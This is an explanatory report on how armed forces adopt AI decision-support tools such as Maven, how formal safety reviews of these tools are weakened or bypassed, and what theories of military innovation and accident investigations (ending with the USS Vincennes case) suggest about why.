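# How armed forces adopt AI decision-support tools, and what happens to safety reviews

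## What military decision-support tools do and how they are reviewed

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse data and give a human decision-maker findings, ranked targets or possible courses of action. Armed forces use these tools to sort intelligence, propose targets, plan supply and draft orders, while a commander formally makes the decisions. By early 2026, every American combatant command (the headquarters that run the country's military operations) held licences for one such tool, the Maven Smart System, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Ukraine has adopted Delta, Israel has adopted Gospel and Lavender, and China is experimenting with its own systems.

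A safety review is any formal check of such a tool before or during use. It may be a technical test, a legal review, a security authorisation or an ethical assessment. Reviews take time and some can end in refusal, which frustrates commanders who want the tools quickly.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military AI by type of system, traces computer support for command decisions to the 1970s, when programs ran on intricate decision trees and engineers added expert knowledge by hand. Machine learning replaced much of that manual work with training on large datasets. This made the tools more capable but also harder to check, since an examiner can read a written rule but has to test a trained model largely by running it on many cases.

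### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, can identify, select and attack a target without further human action. It doesn't have to contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish these weapons from decision-support tools by who makes the decision about a particular object. People using an autonomous weapon decide in advance and in general terms (this type of target, in this area, for this long), and the weapon applies their decision to whatever object it encounters. With a decision-support tool, a person reads the output and then decides what to do about the specific object.

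If an autonomous weapon misclassifies a civilian as a combatant, the attack goes ahead unless something stops it, but the same mistake by a decision-support tool harms nobody until a person believes it and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that safeguards for decision support must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

Military doctrine describes targeting as a cycle, which Blanchard and Bruun condense into four phases: setting goals, finding targets and choosing means, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. Decision-support tools can be used in all four phases, whereas autonomous weapons are used only in the attack phase. The tools' use in setting goals is still mostly an aspiration.

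Countries have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service points out that the American definition depends on the role of the human operator and very little on how sophisticated the technology is. The Pentagon also recognises an intermediate class of semi-autonomous weapons, which can engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected.

The boundary is blurred in practice. The Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a detected target, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself, so a switch moves the same equipment from one category to the other. Connecting decision-support software to weapons also blurs the boundary. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that once a human approves, Maven automatically passes target data and fire orders to the appropriate artillery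 units. This is still decision support because a person has decided, but the outcome then depends almost entirely on how well that person examined the target before approving.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the people using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law of war.

### What the software does

The most familiar function of these tools is detecting objects in imagery. Maven's initial task was to automate object detection in full-motion video, according to Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline*. This kind of vision model learns from labelled pictures, then draws a box around part of a new picture and attaches a label and a score.

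Data fusion combines reports from different sources into one record. The sources can include sensors, imagery, the positions of friendly units, weather, supply data and social media. Palantir, the American company that builds Maven, also sells MetaConstellation, a platform that Wood and colleagues describe as combining satellite, radar, acoustic and ship-tracking data and alerting users when conditions they have set are met. The delicate step is association, which means judging whether, for example, a radar track, a vehicle on video and a radio signal all belong to the same object. A wrong association produces a detailed and persuasive record of an object that does not exist.

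The software can use the fused record to produce a target nomination, which is a proposal to consider a person or object for attack. It may nominate an object that matches a list of military equipment, or a person whose recorded behaviour resembles that of people already under suspicion. Wood and colleagues, drawing on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, describe Lavender as a system that gives individuals a risk score and ranks them by it, using data such as phone metadata, social-media connections and frequent changes of residence. They consider nomination more dangerous than intelligence processing because it lets people hand the gravest part of the judgement to software. They acknowledge that both types of software can make the same mistake, but fewer steps separate a nomination from a killing.

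Matching weapons to targets, which planners call weaponeering, starts from the effect the commander wants. Making a building unusable for a day takes a different weapon from destroying what is inside it. For an air strike, planners must then find an aircraft, crew, escort and refuelling tanker. The American cycle for planned air strikes takes 72 hours. Much of the earlier work of agreeing a target list is done in spreadsheets and slides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that mismatched versions of these files can lead to civilian harm or fire on friendly troops, so the manual process is not a safe baseline for judging the software.

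Software can also draft courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff presents to its commander. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, have changed this kind of software most. Older tools were often very narrow. One uses terrain data to compute which areas an observer at a given point, such as a sniper, can see, and anyone can check its answer with geometry. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) contrasts such tools with early demonstrations of language-model products that resembled an all-purpose "battle buddy". A single user could ask it to identify enemy units, look up facts about a country, analyse intelligence, write courses of action and send commands to an uncrewed vehicle. Nobody can test every question that a user might type into such a system, and its conversational style encourages users to try things that no one has tested.

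Unlike older software, language models can also state falsehoods fluently and give explanations that fit the user's expectations but have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Probasco and her co-authors cite research in which such explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. The studies they rely on date from 2023, and the models have improved greatly since, but in April 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was still warning of novel failure modes and of vulnerability to hacking and manipulation (CNAS 2026).

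### One target nomination, from sensor to strike

In this invented example, a brigade has come under rocket fire, and a drone is filming the valley the rockets came from. A vision model labels a lorry beside a barn as a rocket launcher, with a score of 0.88.

The label may already be wrong. If the developers trained the model on desert footage, wet farmland full of water tankers differs from what it was trained on, and a score of 0.88 can be read as an 88 per cent chance of being right only if someone has checked the scores against results in similar terrain. False flags also make up a larger share of all flags when launchers are rare. Suppose the model finds 95 per cent of real launchers and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of other lorries. In an area with 10 launchers and 2,000 other lorries, it will flag about 10 launchers and 20 harmless lorries, so roughly two flags in three will be false.

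Next, the fusion software links the lorry to a nearby radio signal and to a radar trace of a launch two kilometres away, forty minutes earlier. The record on the screen now shows three sources in agreement, but the launcher may have driven from there to the barn, or it may have gone somewhere else and the lorry belongs to the farmer.

The software nominates the lorry and ranks it third of forty because the commander has given launchers high priority. The first person to act on the nomination is an analyst, who opens the entry, watches the clip and confirms or rejects the label. The ranking determines which entries the analyst checks first and which go unchecked if time runs short. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, can also affect the analyst's decision.

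A targeting officer then checks the location, looks for protected sites nearby and estimates the likely harm to civilians, with a legal adviser at hand. The software can supply a map and a population estimate. If two displaced families moved into the barn after the estimate was made, the software will show the building as empty, and the officer can't tell from the display whether that means there are no civilians or no data.

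The software proposes attacking with a guided rocket from a battery that is in range and has ammunition. It may have the lorry's coordinates slightly wrong, or treat destroying the lorry as the commander's goal when disabling it would be enough. The commander sees the proposal, the label, the three sources and the estimate, and approves, refuses or asks for another look. If the commander approves, the software sends the order to the battery, whose crew fires. By then the lorry may have moved, or a child may have walked up to it.

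Another model then compares pictures from before and after the strike and reports that a launcher was destroyed. If no one examines the wreck, the false label can enter the records as a success and later serve as training data.

Three people with authority to object handled this nomination, but all of them worked from the same record. Unless one of them had the time and means to consult another source, such as fresh footage or a report from troops nearby, their three checks gave little more protection than one.

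### The reviews

Several kinds of review could catch such errors before or after the tool reaches a headquarters. The most detailed public account of who does what in the American reviews is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It applies only to weapons, so it shows how the reviews work but does not establish that a given decision-support tool must undergo them.

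Developmental testing checks whether the software works as its designers intended. The military service acquiring the system runs the tests, usually with the contractor, and the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the standards. For the hypothetical vision model, testers would count missed launchers and false alarms on footage that was not used to train it. A poor result normally sends the product back to the engineers, but the programme officials who weigh that result are also responsible for delivering the tool.

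Operational testing puts the system in front of its real users under realistic conditions, including an enemy who hides, jams and deceives. It would show, for example, whether tired analysts reject a water tanker that the system has wrongly flagged. The services run the trials, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them. Congress created this Pentagon office in the 1980s to be independent of the programmes it examines. The office sets standards, approves the test plans of major programmes and of others placed under its oversight, and judges whether the results meet the standard. It can refuse a test plan or report a failure, but other officials decide whether to field the system.

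A legal weapons review examines whether a state may lawfully use a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Each state's own lawyers conduct the review, and no international body checks it. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon directives require legal reviews when a service acquires or modifies a weapon. If a review finds that any use would be unlawful, the state should not adopt the weapon. Lawyers can disagree over whether a program that only ranks targets is a weapon, means or method of warfare, and therefore whether it needs this review. The review also differs from the legal advice in the invented case, which concerned a single strike on a lorry.

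An authority to operate is the security approval that software must have before it can lawfully run on a military network. A designated official grants it after specialists have examined how the program stores data, who can access it and how an attacker might break it. A secure program can still make mistakes, such as identifying a water tanker as a launcher.

Ethical or risk assessment compares a system with stated principles. The Pentagon adopted five in 2020, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" is the most testable because it requires well-defined uses and testing within those uses throughout the system's life, which is hard for a general-purpose chatbot to meet. Development teams work through guidance from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, which became the Super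 Intelligence Office in autumn 2026. Under the directive, that office evaluates AI in weapons and advises the Secretary of Defense, but its advice alone cannot stop a system. The assessment carries more weight when an official with a veto must consider it. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, and consistency with the principles is one of the requirements.

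Monitoring after fielding checks whether earlier results still hold. The services, the under secretary for research and engineering and DOT&E are jointly responsible for noticing when a change in the design or operating environment calls for new tests. If an autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially from what the three officials approved, the weapon must go back to them for review. Monitoring may be the most demanding type of review when software changes every few weeks. It can lead to retesting or withdrawal, but only if someone records the errors and the record reaches a person with the power to act.

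### Conditions for safe use

Emelia Probasco, Helen Toner, Matthew Burtell and Tim Rudner set out what a commander should establish before relying on such a tool, first in the 2024 paper and then in a longer brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They group the conditions under scope, data and human-machine interaction.

Scope means knowing what the tool is for and where it has worked. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to find flooded buildings in aerial pictures of Houston, which would not necessarily be prepared for Russia or Germany. The paper also separates predictions that rest on physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land, from predictions about people. Better software cannot remove all uncertainty about an enemy's next move, just as a thousand tosses of a fair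 coin do not reveal the next one. The paper warns against some officials' hopes that it can, and quotes a Russian statement about "eliminating uncertainty" in the assessment of a situation.

The data must be good enough to support the tool's conclusions. Armies often have poor data on their own units, and worse data on an enemy who hides and deceives. Wars and uprisings are also rare, so a model meant to predict uprisings has at most a few hundred cases to learn from. With so few cases, Probasco and her co-authors prefer traditional intelligence analysis, which can draw on a fuller understanding of the particular case.

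Human judgement depends partly on how a tool presents its output. A screen that reads "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" encourages users to defer to it. The wording preferred in the 2024 paper is that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same indicators, which leaves users to judge whether the current case is similar. Organisations also have biases. A headquarters that acquires a fast tool may cut the staff who would have checked its output, or use the tool everywhere because it is easy to use. The brief cites the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System as a model. This ship's gun can fire by itself, but crews enable that mode only under strict conditions and by a known protocol.

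Five recommendations follow from this. Commanders should set criteria for when and where a unit may use the tool, and be ready to withdraw it. Operators should train and, for lethal work, pass examinations. Units should be certified regularly. Each unit should have an officer responsible for AI safety, and that officer should record incidents and harms.

The advice is sensible, but it is not based on direct measurement. The four researchers reviewed mostly American products through public statements and advertisements, and they acknowledge that they do not know exactly how the systems work inside. Their conditions come from general research on machine learning and human error. They also place much of the burden on the commander, who can respect a tool's limits only if earlier testing found them and someone passed them on. Caution by commanders therefore complements the formal reviews but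 cannot easily replace them.

### Four outcomes for a review

When an armed force adopts a tool, one of four things can happen to each review. The last example is real, and the others continue the invented case.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retained | The review takes place and can stop use | Operational testers find that the model confuses tankers with launchers, and fielding waits for a correction |
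| Weakened | The review takes place with less staff, scope or power | Half the former number of testers try the model on desert footage only |
| Bypassed | Use goes ahead without a review that the rules required | A headquarters starts using the tool before its compulsory operational test |
| Never applied | No review covered the tool | The senior approval for autonomous weapons does not extend to software that recommends targets |

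Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out the gap in the last row in their policy memo, *AI Decision Support Systems*. They argue that these tools receive little scrutiny because of a flawed presumption that a human remains in control.

Each outcome describes a single review, so one tool can have several. A program may have a valid authority to operate, a hurried operational test and no legal weapons review. A bypass can also be lawful. Pentagon rules sometimes allow officials to waive a requirement, though the tool then goes without that check. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit its use of the waivers in the weapons directive.

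## Theories of why armed forces adopt a technology and drop a safeguard

For four decades scholars have tried to explain why some armed forces adopt a new technology or way of fighting while others ignore it. They have written much less about what happens to tests and legal checks during adoption. The more useful work on that question comes from sociologists and organisational researchers who study accidents in settings such as space flight, nuclear power and aircraft carriers.

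### Ministers, senior officers and promotion

Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), assumes that large organisations try to reduce uncertainty. An army does this through doctrine, its agreed principles for how to fight. Officers who have trained for years in one doctrine have good reason to distrust another, so major change tends to come from outside the army. When a rival grows threatening, political leaders fear defeat and intervene. They lack the expertise to redesign a force, so they rely on "mavericks", unconventional officers willing to work with them.

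His best case is British air defence before the Second World War. The Royal Air Force (RAF) had favoured bombers, but in the late 1930s the government gave priority to fighters. Radar and communications technology already existed in some form. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World's First Integrated Air Defense System* gives most of the credit for turning them into a working system to Henry Tizard, a chemist who advised the Air Ministry, and Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command. The civilians' power was limited, however, because the scientific committee could only make recommendations, which the RAF could reject (Cortes 2026, *Strategy of the Boffins*).

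In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen traces peacetime innovation to analysis and the politics of promotion inside the services. He argues that the RAF could absorb radar quickly because it had already built much of its command and warning network when ministers stepped in. Civilians can speed up a change, but they do not choose the next generation of commanders. Innovation succeeds when respected senior officers form a new idea of how their service will win, turn it into tasks, and open a career path for the younger officers who master those tasks.

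American naval aviation between the world wars fits this account well. Admiral William Moffett and his allies made it possible for officers who flew to reach senior command, so carriers gained advocates at the top of the navy. By contrast, when President Kennedy tried to turn the US Army towards counterinsurgency, officers complied formally, but the work did little for anyone's career and the army changed little.

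Rosen considers wartime innovation harder because a service must first work out what to measure. The British army had tanks from 1916 but understood their value only after it began to judge operations by how much manpower they used up. Services often learn such lessons too late to affect the outcome of the war.

Mykyta Zhuiko, a Ukrainian colonel, objects in Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) that this describes how fast industrial-era armies could change. Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch in February 2024, two years into the full-scale war, after small units and volunteers had worked out how to use drones. Commercial technology and immediate feedback from battle had shortened the process from decades to months or a few years. The objection is persuasive about speed, but Ukraine had been fighting since 2014, and one army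 defending its own territory is limited evidence for a general rule. The line between peace and war is also unclear for other countries. Diplomatic Courier's *Adaptation Under Fire*, a review of a book on wartime change, calls the division artificial and doubts that the Pentagon ever shifted fully to a war footing in its recent conflicts.

Rosen's distinction between innovation and reform may be the part of his argument most useful for understanding decision-support tools. Innovation changes how a major part of the force fights, while reform improves how well it performs a task it already accepts. Software that helps a headquarters work through its existing target list faster counts as reform. It threatens nobody's career and needs no new branch, so it can spread without the long internal struggle that would give sceptics time to object.

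### Culture, capacity and change from below

Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) explains military doctrine by organisational culture, the assumptions that officers share about what their force can and should do. Her best case is France, where politicians cut conscription to one year in 1928, partly because the left feared a professional army. French officers believed that soldiers with so little training could manage only a slow, tightly controlled defensive battle, and they wrote their doctrine accordingly. Officers with other assumptions might have drawn a different conclusion from the same law. Kier therefore argues that the German threat and the politicians' decision cannot explain the doctrine unless the army's culture is also taken into account.

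Porch, in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, rejects the link between doctrine and defeat and argues that France and Britain failed to execute their doctrines effectively. Even if he is right, culture may still have shaped the doctrine. More generally, cultural explanations can be circular, because a scholar who infers a culture from an army's behaviour cannot then use it to explain that behaviour. Culture also changes slowly. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military Culture Does Matter* (1999) traces Germany's victory in 1940 largely to cultural changes that its army made in the early 1920s, and warns that the effects of such changes may take decades to appear and may be unintended.

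In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, separates the financial cost of adopting an innovation from the organisational change it requires. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both money and organisational change, and few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing is cheap but disrupts a group's established way of operating, which helps to explain why old organisations such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it while newer groups did. Critics can reply that organisational capacity is hard to measure before adoption, so analysts may be tempted to infer it from the outcome. The theory also compares whole countries or groups, so it explains less about differences between units of one army.

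*Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin 2017) recounts how Adam Grissom's 2006 review sorted research on military innovation into four schools, which stress relations between civilians and soldiers, rivalry between services, rivalry within a service, and culture. All four looked mainly at change ordered from the top, and Grissom called for research on change that begins with units in the field. The German 88 mm gun is an example of such change, and it shows that users with a pressing problem can discover that formal reviewers are wrong before the reviewers do. The gun was designed to shoot down aircraft, but crews in the Spanish Civil War used it against tanks. A German army review in 1937 dismissed it for that role, yet it became one of the most feared anti-tank weapons of the Second World War.

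Many studies of Iraq and Afghanistan followed Grissom's call, and some of them found drawbacks to local success. Griffin cites Sergio Catignani's work on the British army in Afghanistan, which suggests that when units improvise well, the wider institution can face less pressure to learn. Nina Kollars reached a related conclusion about gun trucks, the supply lorries that soldiers armed for themselves. She found that informal networks solved the immediate problem but did not necessarily leave anything permanent behind. Knowledge of a tool's faults could be lost in the same way. A brigade that discovers that its software confuses tankers with launchers may simply learn to ignore those alerts, and the next brigade then has to discover the fault again.

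Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff argue that armed forces may change by emulating other professional militaries, as well as through leadership or an external shock. An army that sees an ally using software can buy the same product, but it is much less likely to see the ally's tests or know whether they apply to its own terrain and data.

### How safeguards lose their force

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to accept a condition that its own standards once classed as a fault. Hot gas was never supposed to damage the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. When engineers found damage after early flights, they analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. They then came to expect damage, and compared later damage with what they had already accepted. In January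 1986, the contractor's engineers advised against launching *Challenger* in cold weather, but NASA managers challenged their data and the contractor's managers reversed the advice. The shuttle broke up after launch the next day, killing its crew of seven.

Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed the rules. NASA held its readiness reviews before each flight, and the engineers documented the damage. But the reviews had lost some of their power to stop a launch, because people had grown used to the evidence that should have stopped it. An auditor who checks only whether a review took place would record the safeguard as retained.

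Her theory is easier to apply after a disaster than before one. Engineers in every field accept some anomalies, usually with good reason, and the theory offers no sure way to tell sound judgement from the early stages of a failure. It does suggest looking for a limit that moves after each breach, with no new evidence except that no accident has happened.

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), a study of how American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, the US Army officer Scott Snook described "practical drift", the slow departure of daily practice from written procedure through changes that seem reasonable to the people making them. Planners write procedures for the worst case, when every unit depends on every other. On ordinary days the units barely interact, so each one drops the steps that appear to waste its time. Nothing goes wrong until the units suddenly depend on each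 other again, and each acts as if the others still followed the original rules.

Drift can be useful, since people often depart from a procedure because it does not work. Snook reconstructed one accident in great detail, which makes the mechanism convincing but cannot establish how common it is. In Vaughan's account of NASA, the people who applied the standard changed it together and kept a record, whereas in Snook's practical drift, separate groups change their habits without telling each other and the official standard stays as it was.

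In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Charles Perrow argues that even with better procedures, occasional serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling. Complex interactions let small faults combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that each event triggers the next before anyone can intervene. In such systems, an extra safeguard may make matters worse by adding another part that can fail or mislead.

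Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, responded to Perrow's argument by studying "high-reliability organisations" such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organisations ran hazardous operations with far fewer serious accidents than his argument would suggest. They trained constantly, built in overlapping checks, rewarded people for reporting mistakes and, in an emergency, deferred to the people with the most expertise rather than the most senior. Even the most junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck could halt operations.

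Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because a supporter can always say that a safe system has not had its accident yet. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, which repeat similar operations every day and soon learn of their errors, so their findings may not apply to a headquarters that nominates targets. Such a headquarters may go years without a major war, and during one it may never learn which nominations were wrong. Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found that there had been more near-accidents than the good safety record implied, and that organisations sometimes explained their errors away. He concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow.

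A decision-support tool is loosely coupled as long as an analyst can set a nominated target aside and request new footage. It becomes more tightly coupled when the software sends approved targets straight to a gun battery, or when the commander allows only a minute for each decision. The same program can therefore be safe enough in one headquarters and dangerous in another.

### Predictions for a safety review

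None of these scholars wrote about reviews of decision-support software, so the predictions in the table are inferences from the mechanisms they describe. Griffin warns against hastily bringing theories that seem applicable into the study of military innovation, and the warning applies to accident theory too. Each cell predicts what will most likely happen to a review in one situation.

| Explanation | War begins | A commander champions the tool | The tool enters from below |
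|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian intervention | Bypassed if ministers fear defeat more than a scandal | Weakened if the commander has a political patron | Never applied, because the hierarchy blocks the tool until defeat threatens |
| Promotion paths | Weakened, because testers still use peacetime measures | Weakened over years, as able officers prefer fielding tools to testing them | Never applied, and the tool fades without a senior sponsor |
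| Organisational culture | Retained in services that regard checking as part of the craft | Follows the service's habits more than the commander's wishes | Units keep only the checks they already respect |
| Adoption capacity | Weakened, because money arrives faster than trained testers | Weakened if the budget buys licences but no test staff | Bypassed, because a cheap tool needs no purchase that would prompt a review |
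| Adaptation from below | Bypassed, as local changes outnumber reviewers | Weakened, as success in combat replaces testing | Bypassed at first, then weakened when headquarters approves a tool already in use |
| Normalisation of deviance | Weakened in small steps, with the paperwork complete | Weakened, as reviewers have to prove the tool unsafe | Weakened, as each uneventful week counts as evidence of safety |
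| Practical drift | Weakened before the war, which then exposes the gap | Retained on paper, while units develop their own versions | Bypassed, because each unit assumes that another has vetted the tool |
| Normal accidents | Even a retained review misses faults that arise between systems | Extra reviews add complexity and little safety | Unexamined links between tools multiply |
| High reliability | Retained where units have practised it constantly | Retained if junior staff can stop use without penalty | Users supply an informal check if they report errors quickly |

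Several explanations predict a weakened review, but they would leave different evidence. Civilian intervention should produce a dated decision, such as a signed waiver or a new directive, soon after a shock. Normalisation of deviance would produce no such decision, but the acceptable error rate would gradually rise across a series of test reports. Practical drift would leave the rules unchanged, so an investigator would have to watch people at work to detect it. Promotion lists could test the career explanation. If officers who run tests retire early while those who field software become generals, the review will lose capable people even with a full budget.

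These distinctions affect the remedy. Hiring testers solves a shortage of capacity. It does little where commanders ignore what the testers report.

Theories of innovation also tend to treat checks as obstacles. *Delegate to Innovate* (Clare, 2026) has passages headed "Sidelining the Nit-Pickers" and "Schriever as Risk Manager", the latter after Bernard Schriever, the general who led the US Air Force's early ballistic-missile programme. A champion can manage risk well, but under this arrangement the same person decides whether to field a tool and judges whether it is safe.

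A simpler possibility is that officials weigh a review against the harm delay would cause and openly decide not to wait for it. An army close to defeat may be right to do this. A record of the reasons, preferably with a date for completing the missing test, distinguishes such a decision from drift or normalisation.

### Four routes into use

Software reaches military users in several ways, although the theories treat adoption as one event. In the Perry World House memo, the political scientist Sarah Kreps identifies four routes but does not match them to particular reviews. The American procedures give a reasonable idea of which checks would apply to each route.

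Sanctioned programmes have senior sponsors and their own money. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme from which today's Maven Smart System grew, went from training its first algorithms to live operational use in under a year. Sanctioned programmes should face the most reviews, because they have a programme office to arrange developmental tests, apply for an authority to operate and answer questions from lawyers. Moving quickly can still remove some of these reviews. Kreps notes that contracts worth up to $200 million with companies such as OpenAI and Google bypassed lengthy acquisition delays. Some of that time is paperwork, but rules usually require a test result at acquisition milestones, so a contract that avoids a milestone can also avoid the test.

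The second route is through exercises. During Talisman Sabre 2025, allied forces used ConductorOS, sensor-fusion software from the American company BigBear.ai, in live-fire, amphibious and air operations. An exercise tool needs security approval for the network it joins, though officials may limit that approval to the event. Real users operate the software under some pressure, much as they would in an operational test. But an exercise often has no independent evaluator and no pass-fail standard for the tool. Kreps warns that the results may overstate readiness if the exercise lacks the stress and unpredictability of a real adversary. The risk rises if the unit keeps the software afterwards and its commander cites the exercise as proof that the software works.

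Unsanctioned or "shadow" use begins when a unit adapts commercial or open-source software without going through acquisition, so no one reviews the software in advance. If it runs on a military network, the unit has bypassed the authority to operate. Legal and ethical reviewers cannot examine a tool they do not know about, and operational testers have no programme to put on their list. Monitoring may not help either, because the software may not record which inputs led to which recommendation.

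The evidence for this route is partly analogy. Kreps mentions language models that draft intelligence summaries but names no unit that used one this way. In her example from a Pacific exercise, a soldier paired two drones to improve targeting, which was more a new tactic than new software. The messaging apps that Ukrainian soldiers adopted are a closer parallel. They were convenient and encrypted, but they leaked data about who was talking to whom, and the government banned Telegram on state-issued devices only in September 2024. Kreps recommends giving troops approved alternatives for common tasks and having units report any unsanctioned tools they still use. Reporting will work only if units do not immediately lose the helpful tools they report.

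On the fourth route, developers update an approved system during operations. Ukraine's Delta received new functions within days while units were using it in combat. The original version may have passed every required review, but those results don't cover the updated software. A full operational test of each update would take longer than the update remains current, so the only checks that are fast enough are monitoring and automated retesting against a fixed set of cases. American rules for autonomous weapons call for a new review after a substantial change, but twenty small updates can add up to a substantial change even if none of them requires a review on its own. Vaughan's mechanism fits this route closely, because developers compare each version with the previous one and seldom with the version that testers examined.

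A tool can also move from one adoption route to another. A unit may start using software informally, show it to a general during an exercise and see it become an official programme. Officials would then be reviewing a tool that troops already depend on, and refusing approval would mean taking it away.

### What slows adoption in the US military

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) provides evidence from inside one country's forces for checking these theories. Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, interviewed Pentagon officials, Ukrainian soldiers, company staff and academics for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He groups the obstacles to adoption under technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. His main case is autonomous drones, so the findings apply only partly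 to decision-support software.

His account of culture supports Kier and adds that the army, after first resisting a new way of fighting, refused to abandon a poor version of it. In Iraq in 2006 the army paired Apache helicopters with drones, and the brigade's commander recalled that success rates rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95. From 2014 the army tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an ageing drone that needed a long take-off sequence and could not fly in some weather that Apaches could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. The programme still continued until 2025, and in 2021 the army named Steckler's own squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

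Promotion helps to explain that persistence. Officers gained by reporting success, and junior leaders had few ways to report bad news. Rosen regards career incentives as the main driver of innovation, but they can evidently also keep a failing system in use. Reviewers are supposed to report the missing bad news, but they can do so only if they don't depend on the programme for their next post.

Replicator, a Pentagon initiative of 2023, fits poorly with the theory of civilian intervention, because civilian pressure set a target and a deadline but did not bring control over the organisations that had to meet them. The deputy secretary of defence, a civilian, promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but by August 2025 the programme had delivered only hundreds. Two officials who worked on it told Steckler that bureaucratic hurdles were largely responsible, because the money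 came through the services, which insisted on existing contracts and chose the aircraft by committee.

Horowitz's theory is the strongest of these. Steckler explicitly builds on it, and his chapter on integration is mostly about organisational changes that money cannot buy quickly, such as new doctrine and training. During fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. Steckler treats this as a failure to prepare the crew. The delay was also an informal safety check by the person who would bear the consequences. It happened during combat, when checks should weaken according to most of the theories.

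Steckler expects most barriers to remain high in a limited war and to fall in a total war for survival against an equal opponent, although technical, industrial and integration problems would persist. Ukraine cut its testing and approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A soldier explained the attitude to Steckler: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This policy is reasonable for a cheap drone because the pilot sees it crash, but the users of a decision-support tool may get no such signal when it nominates a wrong target.

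Steckler lists testing and oversight as barriers, but he wants to modernise them and criticises the Pentagon's deep cuts to its operational-testing office in 2025. His cases show problems with both slow and fast fielding. The Fire Scout, an uncrewed naval helicopter, flew a year after its 2012 contract but did not receive clearance for operations until 2019, and the navy decided to retire it in 2024. The Switchblade, a small attack drone, reached troops relatively fast after limited initial testing, then performed poorly against jamming on the battlefield in Ukraine. He also argues that soldiers will not use systems they distrust. If so, weaker testing could slow adoption.

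Human oversight varies more than a list of fixed barriers suggests. Pilots described waiting five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The wait depended largely on the rules of engagement and on individual commanders, who can shorten such a check without formally deciding to abolish it.

Software avoids many of the obstacles that hold back drones. It needs no factory, batteries or Chinese motors, and a headquarters can add it to its existing work. Data, training and trust still take time, and leaders can't get them overnight by ordering it. A leader who wants faster results therefore has fewer delays to cut than in a drone programme, and formal reviews are among those that leaders can shorten by order.

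## Accident investigations of earlier automated systems

Armed forces used software to track and classify aircraft long before they used machine learning. After some of the deadliest mistakes, investigators recovered the recorded data, questioned the operators and published findings that show what the checks around these systems missed. The three main cases are American shootdowns of aircraft that posed no threat: an Iranian airliner in 1988, two US Army helicopters in 1994, and two jets, one British and one American, in 2003.

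### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civil and military airfield. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that tracked aircraft by radar, shared data with other ships and could match weapons to targets. Aegis could not recognise types of aircraft, so operators had to work out the type from the aircraft's speed, altitude, course and the code its transponder sent in reply to a radio query.

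Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the minutes before the shootdown for the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The ship's Aegis system had correctly tracked the airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned corridor and sending only a civilian transponder code, but the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

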